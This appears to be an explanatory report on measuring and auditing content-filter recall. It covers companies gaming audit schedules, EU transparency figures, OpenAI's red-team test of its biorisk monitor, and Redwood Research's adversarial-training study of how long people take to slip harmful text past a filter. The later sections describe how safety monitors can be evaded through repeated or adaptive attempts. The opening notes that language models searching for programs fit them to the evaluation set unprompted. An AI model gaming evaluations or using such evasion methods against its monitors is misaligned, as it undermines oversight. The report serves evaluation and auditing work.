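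Filter developers should be cautious about relying on those results. The image test sets contain thousands of useful items, while an audit sample may have only 50 violating ones. Developers may also have a language model search for improvements, and it can try many more versions than a person would. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) found that language models searching for better programs fit those programs to the evaluation set even without being told to.

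### A company that games its auditor

A company may also set out to look better than it is. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a compliance figure over 12 rounds to an auditor who checks some of them. The figure in the simulation is a fairness measure between 0 and 1, not the recall of a filter, but a company could misreport recall in similar ways. It can use five strategies:

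- *Delay*: report the true figure from two rounds earlier.
- *Drift*: add 5 points to the true figure.
- *Cherry-pick*: make five noisy estimates and report the highest.
- *Attrition*: when the true figure is below 0.40, cut the sample from 1,000 people to 100 and add 5 points.
- *OffAuditDrift*: tell the truth in rounds that the auditor will check and add 5 points in the others.

The auditor has five policies. The first is a single check, and the second is a check every third round. The third is to check four randomly chosen rounds, but the company knows which ones. The fourth is to check every third round and also flag any sample of fewer than 500 people. The fifth, escalation, starts with occasional checks and switches to checking every round after the auditor sees a gap of more than 4 points.

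The table gives the average round in which the auditor detected each strategy. Rounds start at 0, and runs without detection count as 12. The true figure started at 0.30 in the attrition simulations, low enough to trigger the strategy, and at 0.50 in the others.

| Strategy | Single check | Every third round | Four random rounds, known to the company | Every third round, with minimum sample | Escalation |
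|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Drift | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Cherry-pick | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Attrition | Never | Never | Never | 2.0 | Never |
| OffAuditDrift | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never |

OffAuditDrift succeeds because the company knows the schedule. Every report that the auditor checks is true, so a more sensitive test or a larger sample wouldn't help. Escalation doesn't help either, since the auditor never sees the gap that would trigger more checks. With checks every third round, the company overstates the figure in eight of the twelve rounds.

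A filter's owner could exploit a known audit schedule without misreporting anything. Suppose the owner lowers the removal threshold in audited weeks, so that recall is 95% in those weeks and 85% in the others. If the auditor samples one week in three, every audit will correctly find a recall of about 95%, while average recall across all weeks is about 88%.

Attrition works for a different reason. The auditor in the simulation allows for sampling error and flags a report only if it differs from the true figure by more than

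1.96 × √(r(1 − r) ÷ n)

where *r* is the reported figure and *n* is the size of the company's sample. When *r* is 0.5, this tolerance is 0.031 for a sample of 1,000 and 0.098 for a sample of 100. An overstatement of 0.05 is therefore too large to hide in the bigger sample but fits easily within the tolerance for the smaller one.

For a filter with a reported recall of 90%, the tolerance would be 1.9 points with 1,000 violating items and 5.9 points with 100. A random sample of 5,000 labeled items would contain about 50 violating ones, so the tolerance would be 8.3 points. The owner could then report 90% when the true recall was 82%, and an auditor using this rule would accept the report.

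Attrition also makes the harm harder to see. Burnat and Davidson measure harm by multiplying the size of the misstatement by the number of people affected. With checks every third round, drift causes 400 units of harm to people covered by the unchecked reports. Attrition causes only 39 units of harm to people covered by those reports, but another 534 to people the company has left out of its reports. Someone who looked only at the people in the reports would conclude that attrition was much less harmful than drift.

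An auditor who checks repeatedly also has to allow for false alarms. In 16.5% of runs with four checks, the rule wrongly flagged an honest company at least once. A stricter threshold that accounted for the number of checks reduced this to 4% but delayed detection of cherry-picking from round 2.7 to round 4.2.

The simulation shows which strategies can work, but not how often companies use them. Burnat and Davidson chose the strategies themselves and set its parameters using summary statistics from published audits. They also assume the auditor learns the exact true figure in each round it audits. A filter auditor would have only an estimate, so small misstatements would be harder to detect than in the simulation.

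### Private schedules and minimum samples

The simplest way to keep a company from planning around the audit schedule is to keep the schedule private. Suppose the auditor secretly picks four of the 12 rounds at random to check. If the company overstates its figure in eight rounds, the auditor has a 99.8% chance of checking at least one of them. If it overstates in only one round, the chance is one in three. Burnat and Davidson expect that OffAuditDrift would no longer be guaranteed to escape detection under a private schedule, but they didn't simulate this.

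The number of checks also needs to be unpredictable. If the company knows there will be exactly four, it can overstate its figure freely after the fourth, when on average 1.6 rounds remain. The auditor can prevent this by deciding separately in each round whether to check, with a one-in-three chance, using the same kind of unpredictable coin as for sampling posts. A company that overstates in eight rounds then has a 96% chance of being checked in at least one of them.

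A private schedule doesn't help if the company gets a warning before each check. Current regulatory practice requires auditors to notify platforms in advance, according to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025). An auditor could announce the audit and then draw a random past week from the filter's logs. The company couldn't go back and run a better filter in that week, but the auditor would need some assurance that the company hadn't altered the logs.

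The defense against attrition is a minimum sample size. In the simulation, a minimum of 500 people exposed the strategy at the first check. But a minimum doesn't reduce the harm to people left out of the reports, and it does nothing against OffAuditDrift. Burnat and Davidson also point out that it would flag honest services with few users, and that a company could challenge any minimum as arbitrary.

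For recall, the floor should apply to violating items, because a sample can be large and still contain very few of them. At the running example's prevalence, a floor of 500 violating items would require labeling about 50,000 randomly sampled items. A small platform might not have 500 violating items. The auditor could combine several months of its traffic, but the resulting average could hide a recent fall in recall.

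### Checking the company against private data

A company can also treat an auditor's test queries differently from other queries. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe a platform that switches to a more lenient moderation model during a fairness audit and switches back afterward. They mention that researchers working with Meta found inconsistencies in data the company had supplied and, in another case, differences in Facebook's recommendation algorithm before and during a study. Neither case shows that Meta intended to deceive anyone.

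They propose that the auditor collect a labelled dataset independently. The auditor sends the items to the platform and checks whether the answers are fair and whether they disagree with the known labels more than an honest model's would. Fairness here means demographic parity, where the model gives two groups favourable decisions at the same rate. A platform that changes its answers to equalize these rates will usually get more of them wrong, which may expose the manipulation.

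The auditor has to keep the dataset private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a platform that knows what the auditor expects can always pass. They assume that at least one fair set of answers would look believable to the auditor, since otherwise the auditor would already know that the platform was unfair. Such a platform can find that set and return it.

If the dataset stays private, the chance of detection depends on how far the auditor's labels are from the nearest perfectly fair set of answers and how much disagreement with the labels the auditor tolerates. If the labels are already perfectly fair, the auditor cannot detect the manipulation, because adjusting the answers towards fairness doesn't move them away from the labels. If these two quantities are equal, detection is certain. Between these extremes, a larger set of queries raises the chance of detection.

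These results assume that the tolerance is wide enough for every honest platform to pass, and that every model within it is equally likely. In practice the auditor has to choose the tolerance. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest starting from the error rate of the best current models, but a platform with an honest but unusual model might still look suspicious.

The method doesn't carry over directly to recall, because faking fairness tends to make a platform's answers less accurate, while faking high recall makes its answers on violating items more accurate. If the platform sends the auditor's queries to human reviewers, they will answer correctly, and the filter will appear to work well when checked against the auditor's labels. Labels on harmless items would help only if the platform faked recall by blocking more of everything during the audit.

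An auditor could instead use records of what the filter did before the audit began. Suppose the auditor has saved copies of ten random violating posts that were still visible a day after posting. If the company alters its logs so that half of its misses look like removals, the chance that the logs agree with all ten records is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. As with the labelled dataset, this works only if the company doesn't know which posts the auditor has saved. The method is also harder to use on a language model, because outsiders rarely see other people's conversations.

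### Testing whether an approved filter has changed

A company might also pass an audit honestly and replace the filter later. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for such a change that needs only a system's outputs. The auditor sends the same prompts to the approved model and the current one, and a program scores each output, for example for toxicity. The auditor then uses a small neural network, trained on the earlier scores, to bet on how the two models' next scores will differ.

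The bets form an e-process like the ones in the previous section, and the auditor again raises an alarm when the stake grows from 1 to 20. The auditor can also set a tolerance so that the guarantee against false alarms covers models that have changed only slightly.

For a content filter, the auditor could send violating items to both versions. Suppose the approved version has a recall of 90% and the current one 69%. The auditor raises the stake by 40% when only the approved version catches an item, cuts it by 40% when only the current version does, and leaves it alone when they agree. If only the approved version catches 22% of items and only the current version catches 1%, the stake should reach 20 after roughly 45 items. The test needs so few because every item is violating and the auditor is looking for a difference between two filters, not measuring the recall of either on live traffic.

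Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three language models to remove their safety training, saved ten altered versions of each, and tested the method on them. With up to 2,000 outputs, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer outputs when the change was larger. When both sets of outputs came from the same model, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 outputs.

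Training Llama 3 on five sets of tasks unrelated to toxicity raised its average toxicity. With a low tolerance and 4,000 outputs, the test detected all five changes every time. It detected each change less often as the tolerance was raised towards the change's true size. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance how much change is acceptable.

Richter and colleagues warn that the test isn't designed to find highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a particular phrase activates. An owner who stopped filtering one rare form of content would probably escape detection too, unless the auditor's items included that form. The auditor also needs a working copy of the approved filter. If the owner runs both versions, it could change both, or recognize the test items and answer them with the approved version.

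Passing the test also doesn't mean recall has stayed the same. If the owner leaves the filter alone while evaders change their content, the approved and current versions will agree on every item the auditor sends. The auditor can detect the fall in recall only with a fresh sample of live traffic.

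## Published recall figures and tests by people trying to evade

The largest online platforms in the European Union must now publish a recall figure for their automated moderation twice a year, and OpenAI has published one for a classifier that guards its language models. To use such a figure, a reader needs to know which items the company tested, how they were chosen and labelled, and whether evaders or developers could react to the test.

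### What EU law requires

Article 15(1)(e) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to describe any automated moderation they use, its purposes and its safeguards, and to give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error of the automated means". Most services report once a year. Very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, report every six months and must break the indicators down by official language.

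The Act doesn't define these indicators. Wei and colleagues found that an early draft of the reporting template required only an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate". The final template, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), requires accuracy, precision and recall separately for each moderation system. Very large platforms first had to use it to report on July to December 2025.

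The instructions are unclear about recall, however. They ask for it "for automatically removed content", which can't be meant literally. Every violating item among the removed ones is a catch, so recall would always be 100%. A platform therefore has to divide its catches by some wider set of violating items, and it could choose any of these:

- all violating items in its traffic, estimated from a random sample
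- all violating items that it eventually acted on, whether software or staff found them
- all violating items in a test set.

In the running example, the filter catches 9,000 of the 10,000 violating items in the traffic, so its recall is 90%. If staff later find 400 of the misses, a platform that counts only the items it acted on would report 9,000 ÷ 9,400, or 95.7%. If staff search less thoroughly and find only 100, the reported figure rises to 98.9%, although the filter hasn't changed.

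Platforms also have to explain their method in a free-text field and give a measure of exposure, such as the percentage of views that went to violating content. The instructions for these fields don't specify a sampling method, sample size or labelling standard, or require a confidence interval. They do list "miss rate or false negative rate" separately from "false omission rate", which is another name for elusion.

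Very large platforms must also undergo a yearly external audit of their compliance with the Act. According to KPMG, this applied to 17 platforms and two search engines for the audit year 2023/2024, and to six more platforms the year after. But an auditor could, without drawing a new sample of traffic, confirm that a platform had reported its recall, so the figure in an audited report may not have been independently measured.

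### What eight platforms reported

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports that eight large social media platforms filed on the new template. The accuracy, precision and recall figures below are the platforms' own, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested items that were violating |
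|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

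If a platform calculated all three figures on the same items, they determine what share of those items was violating:

violating share = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

The numerator is the share of all decisions that were wrong. The denominator is the number of wrong decisions (both misses and wrongful removals) per violating item. For TikTok, this gives 0.082 ÷ 0.085, or about 96%.

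Violating posts are a small part of ordinary traffic, so TikTok, X and Pinterest almost certainly didn't calculate these recall figures from a simple random sample of posts. That alone doesn't make the figures wrong, because recall depends only on the violating posts. But if the sample includes only violating posts that a filter or a moderator had flagged, it leaves out the ones that nobody noticed.

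This seems to have happened at TikTok. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, a trade press summary of TikTok's report for the same period, gives the same two percentages but says that automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and that TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of those decisions as accurate. The "recall" in the template therefore appears to be the software's share of the violating content that TikTok acted on. If so, it leaves out posts that neither software nor staff noticed, and recall on all traffic could be much lower.

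Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy, but these figures can't all describe the same items. A filter with that precision and recall must classify at least 89% of items correctly, whatever share of them violates the rules. Snapchat may have averaged each figure over several classifiers or countries, and such averages don't have to be consistent with one another.

YouTube's recall of 0.15% for users' content would mean that its filters caught only one violating item in about 670. YouTube's accuracy is almost exactly what a filter that removed nothing would score if 1.1% of items were violating. Trujillo and colleagues don't explain the recall figure. YouTube may have calculated recall separately for each classifier, so that items caught only by other classifiers counted as misses. YouTube also gave ranges instead of averages in this part of its report, which makes the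 figure even harder to interpret.

Facebook's 52% and Instagram's 73% are well below X's 98.7%, but they are consistent with recall measured on a random sample of ordinary posts, because the implied share of violating items is so low. Facebook also has suitable data for this, since Wei and colleagues note that it measures prevalence by labelling a sample of the content that users see. If Facebook and Instagram did count misses in ordinary traffic and X didn't, a regulator who ranked the platforms by reported recall would reward X for leaving misses out.

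An overall figure can also hide low recall in particular languages, which evaders could exploit. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, but X covered only seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, so a figure for Belgium would combine posts in Dutch, French and German. Pinterest gave no breakdown.

### Why outsiders can't check the figures

Platforms also have to submit a record of each moderation decision to a public Transparency Database. The eight platforms submitted 630 million records for these six months. Because the records cover only content that platforms acted on, they contain no misses. They also don't identify the content, so a researcher can't relabel it to check precision.

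Even the number of actions is uncertain. Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with each platform's report on how many times the platform had enforced its own terms on its own initiative. For YouTube, excluding ads, the database had 0.17 million actions and the report had 29.95 million. LinkedIn's and Snapchat's reports also had more than 20 times as many actions as the database had for them.

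Suppose a researcher sampled YouTube's visible content and estimated that a million violating items remained. If every action was a correct removal, YouTube's recall would be about 15% using the database's total number of actions and 97% using the report's total. The researcher also couldn't reliably separate what the software caught from what human moderators caught. Facebook and Instagram, for example, reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their database records as fully automated.

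Totals in successive reports can be just as hard to compare. TikTok (2025) counted about 27.8 million removals under its Community Guidelines in the first half of 2025. The second-half total was about 112 million, but it included comments for the first time and also covered advertisements and shop listings.

Other published counts are more useful for estimating precision than recall. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* uses the number of appeals and their success rate to examine whether Meta's enforcement spiked because it was removing more innocent material. An increase in successful appeals could indicate this.

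Trujillo and colleagues also scored the platforms' reports for formatting, consistency and completeness. X, Facebook and Instagram shared the highest score, 4.67 out of 5. The score reflects how well a platform completed the template, so it isn't evidence that X's filters catch 98.7% of violating content.

### OpenAI's figure of 98.7%

In its April 2025 system card (a safety report) for the o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI reported 98.7% recall for its reasoning monitor, a classifier that looks for biological and chemical risks and can block the model's response. Red-teamers, people who deliberately try to make a system fail, had flagged 309 conversations as unsafe during about a thousand hours of work. OpenAI simulated which of these conversations the monitor would have blocked and found that it missed four.

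If these conversations were a random sample of their kind, the exact 95% interval for recall would be 96.7% to 99.6%. OpenAI doesn't give an interval for this figure. It also doesn't give the monitor's false positive rate, so readers can't tell how many legitimate biology questions the monitor would block at this recall.

The interval covers the variation to expect if similar red-teamers collected another 309 conversations in the same way, but not the effect of red-teamers reacting to the monitor. OpenAI simulated the blocking afterwards, so no red-teamer could see the monitor block one approach and then try another. OpenAI acknowledges that the test doesn't simulate "adaptive attacks in which attackers can try new strategies after getting blocked". The company relies on additional human monitoring to deal with such attacks.

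A larger sample would have narrowed the interval, but the estimate would still have covered only people who hadn't reacted to the monitor. With 30,900 conversations and 400 misses, for example, the interval would be 98.6% to 98.8%.

Even an evader who learns nothing can benefit from trying repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1.3% chance of getting through, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 48% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, the attempts wouldn't be independent. Near copies of a blocked request would probably fail too, while an evader who learned from each failure could do better than 48%. OpenAI might also notice the repeated attempts and close the account. The test on 309 conversations doesn't measure any of these effects.

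The monitor missed four unsafe conversations in a thousand hours of red-teaming, or one per 250 hours. The red-teamers' task was to produce unsafe conversations, not to evade the monitor, and they had no feedback from it about which ones it would miss. People with that feedback might need far less than 250 hours to beat it.

The system card also says that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, received an early version of the safeguards to evaluate. It doesn't say how many people tested them, how long they spent or what they found.

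### The same filter measured in two ways

An earlier paper, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), reported both a filter's recall and the time people needed to beat it. A language model added one sentence to a short excerpt from a story, and the filter had to reject any sentence that introduced an injury to a character. The researchers, at the AI safety group Redwood Research, chose this task as a simple test case for systems in which a single failure could be catastrophic.

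Researchers trained a filter to detect snippets with injuries, then used adversarial training to make three more versions, each trained with additional examples from attempts to fool earlier versions. To estimate recall, they collected 100,033 new snippets without selecting for injuries and had at least two people label each one. The labellers found 2,447 snippets with injuries. Three versions each missed two of these, and the other missed three.

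The researchers also paid contractors to write snippets that contained an injury but got past the filter. Some of them had an editing tool. The table compares the first version of the filter with the last, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | First version | Last version |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among 2,447 injurious snippets | 2 | 2 |
| Recall | 99.9% (99.7% to 99.99%) | 99.9% (99.7% to 99.99%) |
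| Minutes per success, with the tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |
| Minutes per success, without the tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |

Adversarial training doubled the time that contractors needed, but the random sample showed no improvement and contained too few misses to reveal one. If adversarial training had halved the miss rate on ordinary snippets, the researchers would have needed more than two million labelled snippets for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, assuming separate samples. They point out that random sampling is a very expensive way to measure a filter that rarely fails.

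The filter achieved this recall by being strict enough to reject about a quarter of the harmless snippets, so only about 9% of the snippets it rejected contained an injury. This did little harm to the stories, because the generator could keep producing sentences until the filter accepted one. In a blind comparison, people liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. A social platform couldn't remove a quarter of its users' harmless posts, so it would have to accept lower recall.

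The experiment also shows why a filter's recall on a set of attacks depends on which filter the attackers were targeting. A contractor's snippet counted as an attack only if the target version let it through, so every version had a recall of 0% on the attacks aimed at it. The last version caught many of the attacks aimed at earlier ones. OpenAI's red-teamers weren't selecting conversations that got past its monitor, so the monitor's recall of 98.7% is probably higher than it would be on conversations aimed at the monitor.

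Someone also has to check that each apparent success is a real violation. Labellers judged that 84% of the final set of 1,584 attacks written with the tool contained an injury. Counting all 1,584 as successes would have made the filters look almost a fifth easier to beat.

### What time per success measures

The 26-minute result is the average time the contractors took per success, and it can't be converted into recall on ordinary traffic. Even recall on the contractors' own attempts depends on how quickly they worked. If they tried 20 snippets an hour, about one in nine got through, so the filter caught 88% of their attempts. If they tried 60 an hour, it caught 96%.

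How much protection the extra time provides depends on how long evaders are willing to try. If successes come at a steady rate, the chance of at least one success within *t* minutes is

1 − e^(−t/m)

where *m* is the average number of minutes per success. With the tool, the two versions of the story filter give these chances:

| Time an evader spends | First version (13 minutes per success) | Last version (26 minutes per success) |
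|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 32% | 17% |
| 1 hour | 99% | 90% |

Doubling the time per success stops nearly half of the people who would have succeeded within five minutes, but fewer than one in ten of those willing to spend an hour.

If nobody succeeds in *T* hours of testing, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the average time per success is more than *T*/3 hours. A 300-hour test with no successes would therefore support a claim of at least 100 hours per success.

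That claim applies only to people with similar skills and access, and only if they don't improve with practice. Three hundred people who each spend an hour put in the same total time as three people who each spend a hundred hours, but only the group of three has much time to learn how the filter behaves. A test with many brief attempts may therefore be a poor guide to the filter's recall against a patient evader.

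One skilled tester can also change the result considerably. Suppose nine testers each average 200 hours per success, while an expert averages ten. If all ten work for the same length of time, the group will average 69 hours per success, compared with 200 without the expert.

In Ziegler and colleagues' study, contractors tended to write snippets with borderline injuries, especially against the stronger versions of the filter. The researchers, using the same tool, were able to write snippets with more obvious injuries, partly because they used different strategies. The contractors' results therefore understated how serious a failure a skilled person could produce.

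Companies can try to attract more skilled testers by offering a bounty, a payment to outsiders who find a way past the filter. The payment affects who takes part and how hard they try. If nobody claims it, the filter may be strong, or the payment may have been too small to attract capable people. For others to interpret the result, the company needs to publish the number of successes, the number of serious participants, and the hours they spent.

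Testers at a government institute may have advantages that ordinary evaders lack, such as early access or information about how the filter works. These advantages help them find weaknesses before release, but an outsider might need longer to find the same weaknesses, so a report of the test should describe the testers' access.

The time per success also measures only how long it takes to discover a way past the filter. If one person needs 100 hours to find a reliable method and then shares it, others may be able to use it in minutes. The company may be able to fix that weakness, but it would then need a new test to measure how long the updated filter takes to beat.

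### Which number to publish

Wei and colleagues want platforms to report sampled recall alongside precision. An advantage of sampled recall is that two auditors who randomly sample the same logs and use the same labelling standard should get similar results. The figure also reflects what ordinary users encounter, including violations by people who don't try to evade the filter.

Ziegler and colleagues want to avoid even one catastrophic failure, and very low failure rates are hard to measure. They propose measuring both the failure rate on examples designed to cause failures and how hard it is to find a new failure. These measures better reflect what a determined evader could do, but another team of testers could get quite different results.

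Companies can make both recall figures and the results of evasion tests look better than they should. A platform can calculate recall without counting the violations it never noticed, as TikTok appears to have done, and a developer can hire inexperienced testers or end a test early. Requiring companies to publish their methods would make these problems easier to spot. For evasion tests, they would publish the number of testers, their experience and access, the hours they worked and what counted as a success. They can withhold the successful attacks so that evaders can't copy them.

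The better headline figure depends largely on whether harm builds up over many items or can come from a single one. At 26 minutes per success, a person working an eight-hour day would get about 18 items past a filter. That would make little difference on a platform where the filter already misses thousands of hateful comments a day, so sampled recall would be more informative there. If a language model could help someone make a biological weapon, a single success might be enough, and a recall of 98.7% or even 99.9% would offer limited reassurance.

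A developer could use one red-teaming campaign to report both a monitor's recall and the time needed to evade it. OpenAI's test measured recall on conversations that red-teamers had produced without reacting to the monitor. If they had then continued with the monitor switched on, OpenAI could also have reported how many hours they needed to get past it.
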